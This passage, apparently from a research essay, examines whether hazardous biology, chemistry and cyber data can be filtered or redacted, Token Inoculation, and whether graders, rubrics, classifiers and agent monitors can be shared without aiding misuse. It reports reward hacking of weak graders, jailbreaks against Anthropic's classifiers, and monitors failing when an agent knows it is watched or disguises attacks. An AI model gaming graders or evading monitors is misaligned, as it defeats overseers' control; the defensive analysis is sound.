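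cost of undoing a filter = computing + obtaining the removed data

For proteins, the second expense is close to zero because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left it out of their estimate, noting that other kinds of data may differ. For expert reasoning data, this expense can be much larger. A thousand new worked solutions would cost roughly $222,000, compared with $80 for computing, and an attacker would also need specialists willing to write them.

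A developer therefore gains little by filtering hazardous worked solutions out of an open-weight model's training data if it then publishes those solutions or a supplier leaks them.

Filtering also creates a dangerous collection, because somebody has to gather examples of the hazardous text to be removed. Alongside WMDP, Li and colleagues assembled a set of biology papers for use in removing hazardous knowledge from models, which researchers can download after registering. O'Brien and colleagues used this set of 24,453 documents to build their list of suspicious words, and then used the same documents to attack their filtered models. Those papers had already been published, but a similar collection of unpublished expert solutions would need the strictest controls.

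The protein study gives some support to restricting only a narrow class of data, as the Biosecurity Data Levels do. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training entries) had about 63% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The model's performance also fell mostly on the virus families that the team had removed.

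### Harmless neighbours and scattered pieces

The argument so far assumes that an attacker needs the removed data or something very close to it, but a result in chemistry gives reason to doubt this. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, January 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material from a closely related field closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry skill between it and a much stronger model.

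Redacting hazardous records cannot prevent that part of the gain, so the case for redaction must depend on what those records would add to it.

The result also makes it harder to separate safe records from dangerous ones by topic, since records that name nothing dangerous can still help teach a dangerous skill. The same problem has arisen without models. Holtcamp describes Arthur Galston, a botany student who published a thesis in 1943 on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers read it and used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange.

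Holders could use testing to help decide which records to release. Before releasing a large set of harmless records, a laboratory could train a model on them in a sealed research environment, test it on hazardous questions and compare its score with that of a model trained on already published material. If the new records don't raise the score, the holder can publish them whatever their topic. If they raise it a lot, the holder could release a smaller set or choose cases further from the hazard, since the Evo 2 trials suggest that transfer weakens with distance. The same test would show whether a harmless analogue is too close to the case it replaces.

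Readers may also be able to reconstruct redacted content from several records. For example, three published PCR records might each leave out the diagnosis of the pond sample. A reader could still work it out by combining the first record's explanation of what a working control rules out, the second's note that some samples contain substances that block the enzyme, and the third's recommendation of dilution for an unrelated reason. A model with all three records in its prompt could do so faster, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering does not remove a model's ability to use supplied text.

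Different holders can also redact the same knowledge in different ways, so a detail that one removes may survive in another's records. They would do better to agree on which details to remove, and Lewis and colleagues' rule suggests starting with the one hardest to discover. But they would need a shared list of the most dangerous details, and a leak of that list would do more harm than most of the records.

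### Marking sentences instead of deleting them

Another drawback of deletion is that a model may need to know something about a hazard to recognise it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose Token Inoculation, which leaves the hazardous sentences in the training data and puts a special marker in front of each one.

The model first continues its general training on text in which the marker precedes hazardous sentences. It then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker when serving the public, so the model refuses by default. Users can't get answers by typing the marker themselves, and in tests this made refusals slightly more common.

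The table compares the method with two alternatives on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | Correct on WMDP biology questions | Correct on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training to refuse, without the marker | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (the best of the methods tested) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
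| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Ordinary refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers but also made the model refuse many harmless biology questions. Token Inoculation provided somewhat less protection but kept 93% of the original model's score on harmless questions. When the test was given without answer options, judge models found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of responses after Token Inoculation, compared with 13.8% after unlearning and 45.0% for the original model.

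Lee and colleagues also tested whether models refuse more accurately when they know more about the hazard. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones, but the correlation across 24 runs was only moderate (0.54). If the same holds for models that check other models, a checker trained only on redacted records would raise more false alarms.

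The refusals remain imprecise. The model refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions when they were asked without answer options, while the original model tried to answer all of them. The marker's placement depends on a keyword score and a threshold. A threshold that marks too few sentences lets hazardous answers through, and one that marks too many makes the model refuse more harmless questions. Companies also differ in what they consider hazardous, and for now each would have to mark its data and train its model again to change what its model refuses. The team has tried the method only on models that had already finished their normal training.

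The most serious limit of marking is that it requires the company to keep the model's parameters private. The hazardous knowledge is still in the model, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to stop an attacker who can retrain it. Marking is therefore an option for closed models but is unsuitable on its own for open-weight ones. It also doesn't make a dataset safer to publish, because a marked record still contains every word of the original, and the markers would identify the hazardous sentences to anyone who obtained a leaked copy.

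## Can oversight data be separated from dangerous capability?

A developer might avoid having to redact hazardous records by collecting only records that help people check a model's answers without teaching anyone to produce them. An overseer needs to know that an answer is wrong or hazardous, but doesn't need to know how to write a correct one. If checking and producing require different knowledge, laboratories could share oversight data widely, even in dangerous fields.

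### What a checker needs and what a learner gains

This example again treats the fix for an inhibited PCR as if it were dangerous knowledge. The table ranks the records from the pond-water case by how much a learner could learn from them, from least to most.

| Record | What a checker gets | What a learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating, with its question | How cautious to be with the request | Which questions worry specialists |
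| Verdict that the annealing answer is wrong | Grounds to reject that answer | One false lead fewer |
| Step labels | The step where the reasoning fails | The steps that are safe to build on |
| Critique | A reason that also exposes the same mistake elsewhere | The overlooked control, which points towards the cause |
| Final answer | Something to compare with a model's answer | The remedy for this failure |
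| Rubric | A way to score any answer to the question | Everything a right answer contains |
| Worked solution | One correct line of reasoning, though a good answer may take another | The remedy, and a method for the next failure |

The safest records are the least useful to checkers. Worked solutions are a partial exception to this trade-off, because they teach a learner the most but a checker with a rubric can usually manage without them. A developer who wants only oversight data could therefore leave them out and lose little.

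A "correct" verdict can reveal much more than an "incorrect" one. If twenty explanations of the blank gel are equally likely, ruling one out improves a guesser's chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19, while confirming one gives the answer. A data holder could therefore publish the "incorrect" verdicts and withhold the "correct" ones. But a checker trained only on those verdicts would have no examples of answers it should accept, and ruling out nineteen of the twenty explanations would still reveal the right one.

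### How a grader makes a weak model useful

The main objection to separating the two kinds of data is that a good grader can itself be used to produce good solutions. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* that scientists can often assess a solution easily but find it much harder to generate one. For example, measuring whether a molecule dissolves in water is easier than designing one that does. Where this holds, someone with a poor model and a good grader can have the model guess many times and use the grader to pick out the good answers.

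In the earlier example, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 independent attempts. The fifty answers are not much use by themselves, because only two or three are likely to be right and the user can't tell which. A perfect grader can pick out a right answer whenever there is one, so the model and the grader together succeed 92% of the time, even though the grader never writes an answer.

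Real graders make mistakes. If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts, 50 of them right, it accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 32% of the time. In general:

P(right, if accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the model's chance of being right, s is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

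| Model is right | Grader accepts right answers | Grader accepts wrong answers | Accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |

A grader that rejects half of the right answers but rarely accepts a wrong one is much more useful to a misuser than a lenient grader. Overseers also want a grader that rarely accepts wrong answers, so any improvement in this respect that helps them catch a model's errors also helps a misuser pick out its correct answers.

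Even a 32% success rate would matter in a laboratory, where each trial might take weeks. Someone who tested the model's answers one by one would need about 20 trials on average to find one that works, but only about three with the grader's help.

More attempts do not raise the 32% figure if the user takes the first accepted answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that false positives in software tests limit the gains from repeated attempts, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Adding another grader with the same error rates would raise the figure to 81% if the two graders' mistakes were independent. Asking the same grader twice helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

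Early methods for choosing among repeated attempts often missed the correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), repeated attempts eventually produced a correct answer for more than 95% of problems, but the accuracy of selection by voting or by reward models, which are trained graders, stopped improving before 100 attempts. More recently, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on a set of real programming problems. It solved 67.0% in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. A selector that rejected doubtful solutions and compared the rest in pairs reached 76.4%, or about 78% of the possible gain, without seeing the tests that decided which solutions were correct.

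In the same study, a selector got better at choosing among a fixed set of a different model's solutions when it could read more of the surrounding code. When comparing a good solution with a bad one, it went from about 4 percentage points better than a coin toss to about 9, and the share of the possible gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. Expert rubrics might bring out hidden skill in biology in the same way.

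Voting can amplify even a slight preference for right answers. If a selector is right 54% of the time, about 940 independent votes are enough to cut the error rate in a comparison below 5%, according to a formula that Sunkaraneni and colleagues derive. At 59%, about 185 are enough. These figures are optimistic because votes from a single model aren't fully independent. A selector with a systematic bias can make the results worse, and no selector helps if the model never produces a right answer.

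### Labels that run out and graders that don't

A file of 10,000 expert verdicts covers 10,000 answers. A model in training soon writes new answers, for which the file has no verdicts. A reusable grader can score new answers indefinitely, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning.

The chemistry project by Narayanan and colleagues used a common formula to decide how much each scored answer should change the model:

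advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes 20 answers about the blank gel and one is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The right answer has an advantage of about +4.4, and each wrong one about −0.2. The training algorithm makes the reasoning behind the right answer much more likely and the reasoning behind each wrong one slightly less likely. The model may then get two right in its next 20 attempts. If all 20 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

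The chemists therefore began by fine-tuning their model on 14,021 examples of another model's reasoning. They kept examples with wrong answers because the other model succeeded less than 1% of the time on many tasks. They then trained their model on 640,730 harmless and useful problems, such as changing how well a molecule dissolves, and used computer programs and predictive models to grade its answers. The trained model outperformed leading general models and human experts at designing molecules.

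A model can still learn from a mediocre grader. With the error rates in the example, two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, but each right answer is nine times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one. Random mistakes therefore slow the training without reversing it. Systematic mistakes do more damage because the model learns to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a weak grader scored answers against rubrics, the training score kept rising while the rating from three stronger judges levelled off. For example, the weak grader gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. Narayanan and colleagues had a similar problem with molecules that satisfied the grader but contained undesirable parts, and had to add another reward to discourage such molecules.

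Developers can turn fixed labels into a grader with some computing. OpenAI did this with the PRM800K labels, and anyone with enough hazardous labels could try the same. Developers can also train a model without a separate grader. On several broad tests in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), models trained this way matched or beat models trained with a grader. A file of reference answers may therefore be dangerous even if nobody has built a grader from it.

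Developers can also build graders for biology with little expert help. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a project that trained a small language model using rewards from a predictive model of cells. *BioAlchemy* (2026) drew more than 345,000 problems from biological literature, and reinforcement learning on them improved a model's scores on biology tests by 9.12%. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains graders of individual reasoning steps on labels that are cheaper but less reliable than experts' labels. If such methods also work for hazardous questions, withholding expert verdicts will offer less protection. But predicting how a cell responds is a different task from diagnosing a failed experiment, so expert judgement is still somewhat hard to replace.

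### A drug-design model turned around

Someone can also use a grader for the opposite of its intended purpose. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with drug-design software that proposed molecules and penalized those a model predicted to be toxic. The team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug research, the software then generated tens of thousands of candidates within hours, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction, and the team withheld the operational details.

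King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the result as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. However, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical agents. By the marginal-risk test, a new candidate adds little for an attacker who could use an old one. Making a molecule is also a separate obstacle from finding it.

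The case still shows how a protective tool can become hazardous. The toxicity score measured the dangerous property itself and applied to any molecule the software proposed, so it could guide a search for toxic molecules. A severity rating like those in DualChem applies to a question and can't rank possible answers to it. A classifier that recognises talk of weapons can score any text, but someone who reversed it would get text that sounds like weapons talk, whether or not the content was correct.

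### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is perhaps the clearest case for separation. The agency could not share classified weapons knowledge, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, which they could share with the company because of its classification level.

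Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, some worrying and some benign, based on examples from the agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The agency checked that the classifier's verdicts matched the intended labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

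The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still flag none of them.

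False alarms matter more in real use than the test suggests, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms after deployment, when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test queries from company staff who didn't know it was running.

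The agency helped to build a working safeguard without releasing its secrets. But people who knew the secrets wrote the list and checked the results, so the method may be harder to copy in biology, where no American agency has a comparable role. The classifier is also narrow, judging only whether a conversation is worrying. The published tests do not cover whether the technical advice in the conversation would work.

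### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also start from a set of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. One constitution, for example, allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making certain banned chemicals. A model generates examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges from the rules, and the developer trains a classifier on the examples. Nobody has to write a solution to a dangerous problem to train the classifier.

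The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table uses Anthropic's figures to compare the first generation, from 2025, with its 2026 successor.

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
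| Resistance to attack | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable. The first comes from 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews such safeguards, while people made the attempts against the successor. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked across all the target questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that experts outside the company's reward programme had found such methods against an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

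The successor costs little to run because it works in two stages. A probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. *Exstill* describes a similar system at Google DeepMind, which sends about 8% of traffic to a second model and performs better than that model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

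*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to a classifier that anyone can download. Its rules fill 46 files, including one on chemical weapons, and divide into 2,940 subcategories. The harmful categories are paired with descriptions of related legitimate uses, so the classifier also learns what to allow.

Rules can be brief partly because the models trained on them already encode some scientific knowledge. Anthropic made several of its classifiers by fine-tuning versions of Claude. Even if the fine-tuning data contains no hazardous solutions, these classifiers start with the knowledge already encoded in Claude, and their precision may depend on it.

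Lee and colleagues' work on Token Inoculation offers some evidence for this. When they mapped questions by a model's internal activity, 43% of ordinary virology questions fell within the region that held most of the hazardous ones. A model trained only to refuse hazardous questions also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while a model that had also learned the hazardous answers refused 33 of them.

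### Recognising a topic and judging an answer

A checker can often decide whether to block a conversation by recognising its subject and apparent purpose. It doesn't need to know whether the advice would work, because blocking a recipe for a weapon harms nobody even if the recipe would fail. Indicators and written rules are therefore enough for many of these decisions.

A rulebook needs more detail to draw finer distinctions, even in a field without technical secrets. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a harassment rulebook that runs to more than 300 lines because removing any rule would leave some borderline case unsettled. In virology, borderline cases would depend on technical details, so a rulebook precise enough to settle them could show a reader which details make harmless work dangerous.

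Developers need to judge technical correctness to measure how dangerous a model has become and to supervise legitimate work close to a hazard, such as vaccine research, where a plausible mistake can waste months. Sorting answers by topic doesn't help with this supervision, because the right and wrong answers concern the same subject.

In Anthropic's tests of whether a jailbreak had obtained anything useful, Cunningham and colleagues had models write a rubric for each question and check how much detail the answer contained. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. A detailed but mistaken answer might still be counted as harmful, so meeting this threshold doesn't show that the advice would work.

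Assessing answers more closely is slow. For *SciHazard*, three doctoral candidates assessed answers to 173 hazardous questions. Each answer took an average of 1.47 hours, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. When they gave each answer a single rating for harm, their agreement was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they separately rated whether the answer would work and how much it added to public knowledge, agreement rose to 0.81 and 0.77 respectively.

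The automated judge in the same study had a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts at 0.55 when asked directly whether an answer would work. Agreement rose to 0.76 when it used a ten-item checklist of the resources, steps and confirming tests that a workable answer needs. The checklist was based on searches of public and specialist sources. The detail that improved oversight here was also hazardous, because a list of what a dangerous procedure requires is close to an outline of the procedure.

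Expert rubrics can also make automated grading practical. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested 11 language models on instructions for common laboratory techniques. Their grader scored answers about as well as human experts when it used the team's rubrics. They call the result preliminary and want a more rigorous test. If it holds up, a small amount of expert time could let an overseer, or anyone else who obtains the rubrics, grade a very large number of answers.

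### Why cybersecurity is different

In biology, a checker can reject an answer without revealing the right one, but in cybersecurity the most useful verdict identifies where a program is weak. The programmer needs that location to fix the flaw, but it also shows an attacker where to start. When a grader ranks reports of flaws by seriousness, defenders can use the ranking to prioritize repairs and attackers can use it to choose targets.

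Withholding expert verdicts also achieves less in cybersecurity, because an attacker can test code by running it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that these checks can make a trained selector unnecessary. Expert judgement is still valuable for flaws that no program can easily confirm, such as confusing permissions in a large organisation.

Withholding all records about a software flaw until it is patched protects defenders better than restricting records by type. A critique and a worked solution that concern the same flaw are equally dangerous before the patch, and both are much less dangerous afterwards.

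Another kind of oversight checks whether an AI agent has permission for its actions. A monitor can compare the actions with the agent's assignment and raise an alarm if the agent contacts a system outside the agreed limits. This requires a clear assignment and a record of the actions, but little skill at breaking into systems. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for signs of misalignment, and that this takes significant computing power.

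*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning on safety judgements improved models' ability to assess an agent's actions, but prompting did not. Monitors became less reliable when the agent knew it was being watched, though sending selected cases to people recovered much of the loss. If an agent disguises an attack as routine maintenance, the monitor may need the same technical knowledge as a grader of attacks to recognise it.

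### Practising on harmless fields

Researchers could avoid much of the problem by developing oversight on harmless subjects, such as failed PCRs, and applying it to dangerous ones later. How well this works depends on whether they want to carry over a method, a trained checker or a measurement of the checker's reliability.

The methods seem to carry over to new fields fairly well. Lee and colleagues developed Token Inoculation in biology and then applied it to cybersecurity, where it again balanced safety and usefulness better than the alternatives they tested. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selection method recovered 85% and 77% of the possible gain on two mathematics tests, close to its result in programming. Each method still needed information about the new field. Lee and colleagues, for example, had to train on hazardous material to teach the model what to refuse.

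There is less evidence on trained checkers. OpenAI's mathematics grader also chose better answers to a small set of chemistry questions. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) presents a checker for answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and finds that step-by-step reasoning before the verdict is essential for complex answers. School chemistry questions are very different from dangerous laboratory problems, and checking an answer against a reference is easier than judging it without one.

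If a checker trained on harmless chemistry can judge hazardous chemistry, its developers don't need hazardous records to train it, but the checker could help someone select dangerous answers. Using harmless data therefore makes the work safer for the people who handle the files without making a capable checker safe to release. If the checker can't judge hazardous chemistry, its developers still need the hazardous records.

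Reliability is the hardest property to transfer from harmless subjects to hazardous ones. RAND tested five methods of automated grading on open-ended tasks such as essay writing, but a method's accuracy on essays is weak evidence of its accuracy in virology. Models may also behave differently in hazardous fields, because their training to refuse can make answers short or evasive and introduce unfamiliar kinds of error.

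A developer could deal with this by building the method on harmless data and testing it on a small hazardous set in a sealed environment. To estimate a checker's catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the set would need about 140 known errors if the checker catches about 90% of them, and about 385 if it catches about half. At the pace of the *SciHazard* experts, judging 385 answers would take about 570 hours. A large laboratory could manage that, and the set could be much smaller than the thousands of records needed to train a checker from scratch.

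Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty without any hazardous data. They could develop a checker on bread that won't rise, test it on PCR, and then do the same with many other pairs of harmless subjects. If scores usually fell by only a few points in the second subject, a large drop in virology would be less likely, though the sealed test would still be necessary.

### Which records can be separated

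In the table, "separable" means a holder could share the record or tool widely with overseers without adding much to anyone's dangerous capability. "Partly" means sharing would need limits on amount, detail or access. The ratings are judgements about hazardous versions of each record, and nobody has measured most of them directly.

| Record or tool | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
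| Severity rating, with its question | Partly: guides a monitor but shows what specialists fear | Partly: rates the question without ranking possible answers, but draws attention to it | Partly: shows which weaknesses matter most until owners patch them |
| A few "incorrect" verdicts | Separable: many other explanations usually remain | Separable: ruling out one answer rarely reveals the right one | Separable: an attacker can usually learn the same by running the code |
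| Step labels in bulk | Partly: show where reasoning fails but could train a grader | Partly: could train a grader, though labels from harmless subjects may already supply some of the skill | Partly: show which step of an attack failed, which a failed run may not |
| Critique | Not: explaining a failure often points to the remedy | Not: a correction can supply the missing practical detail | Not: names the weakness that both sides are looking for |
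| Rubric | Not: lists what a workable answer contains | Not: lists the same and can supply a training reward | Not before a patch; partly afterwards, because the method remains useful |
| Worked solution | Not: conveys the remedy and scarce know-how | Not: conveys the method along with the result | Not before a patch; partly afterwards, for the same reason as a rubric |
| Classifier of hazardous topics | Separable: broad rules are enough, though fine distinctions need more knowledge | Separable: broad rules can tell homework from banned chemicals | Partly: defenders and attackers make the same requests |
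| Monitor of an agent's permissions | Separable: compares the work with an approved plan | Separable: compares orders and steps with an approved plan | Separable unless the agent disguises its actions |
| Reusable grader of correctness | Not: each wrong answer it rejects can save weeks of laboratory work | Not: it can steer a search for harmful results | Not, but withholding it achieves little where a program can test the attack |
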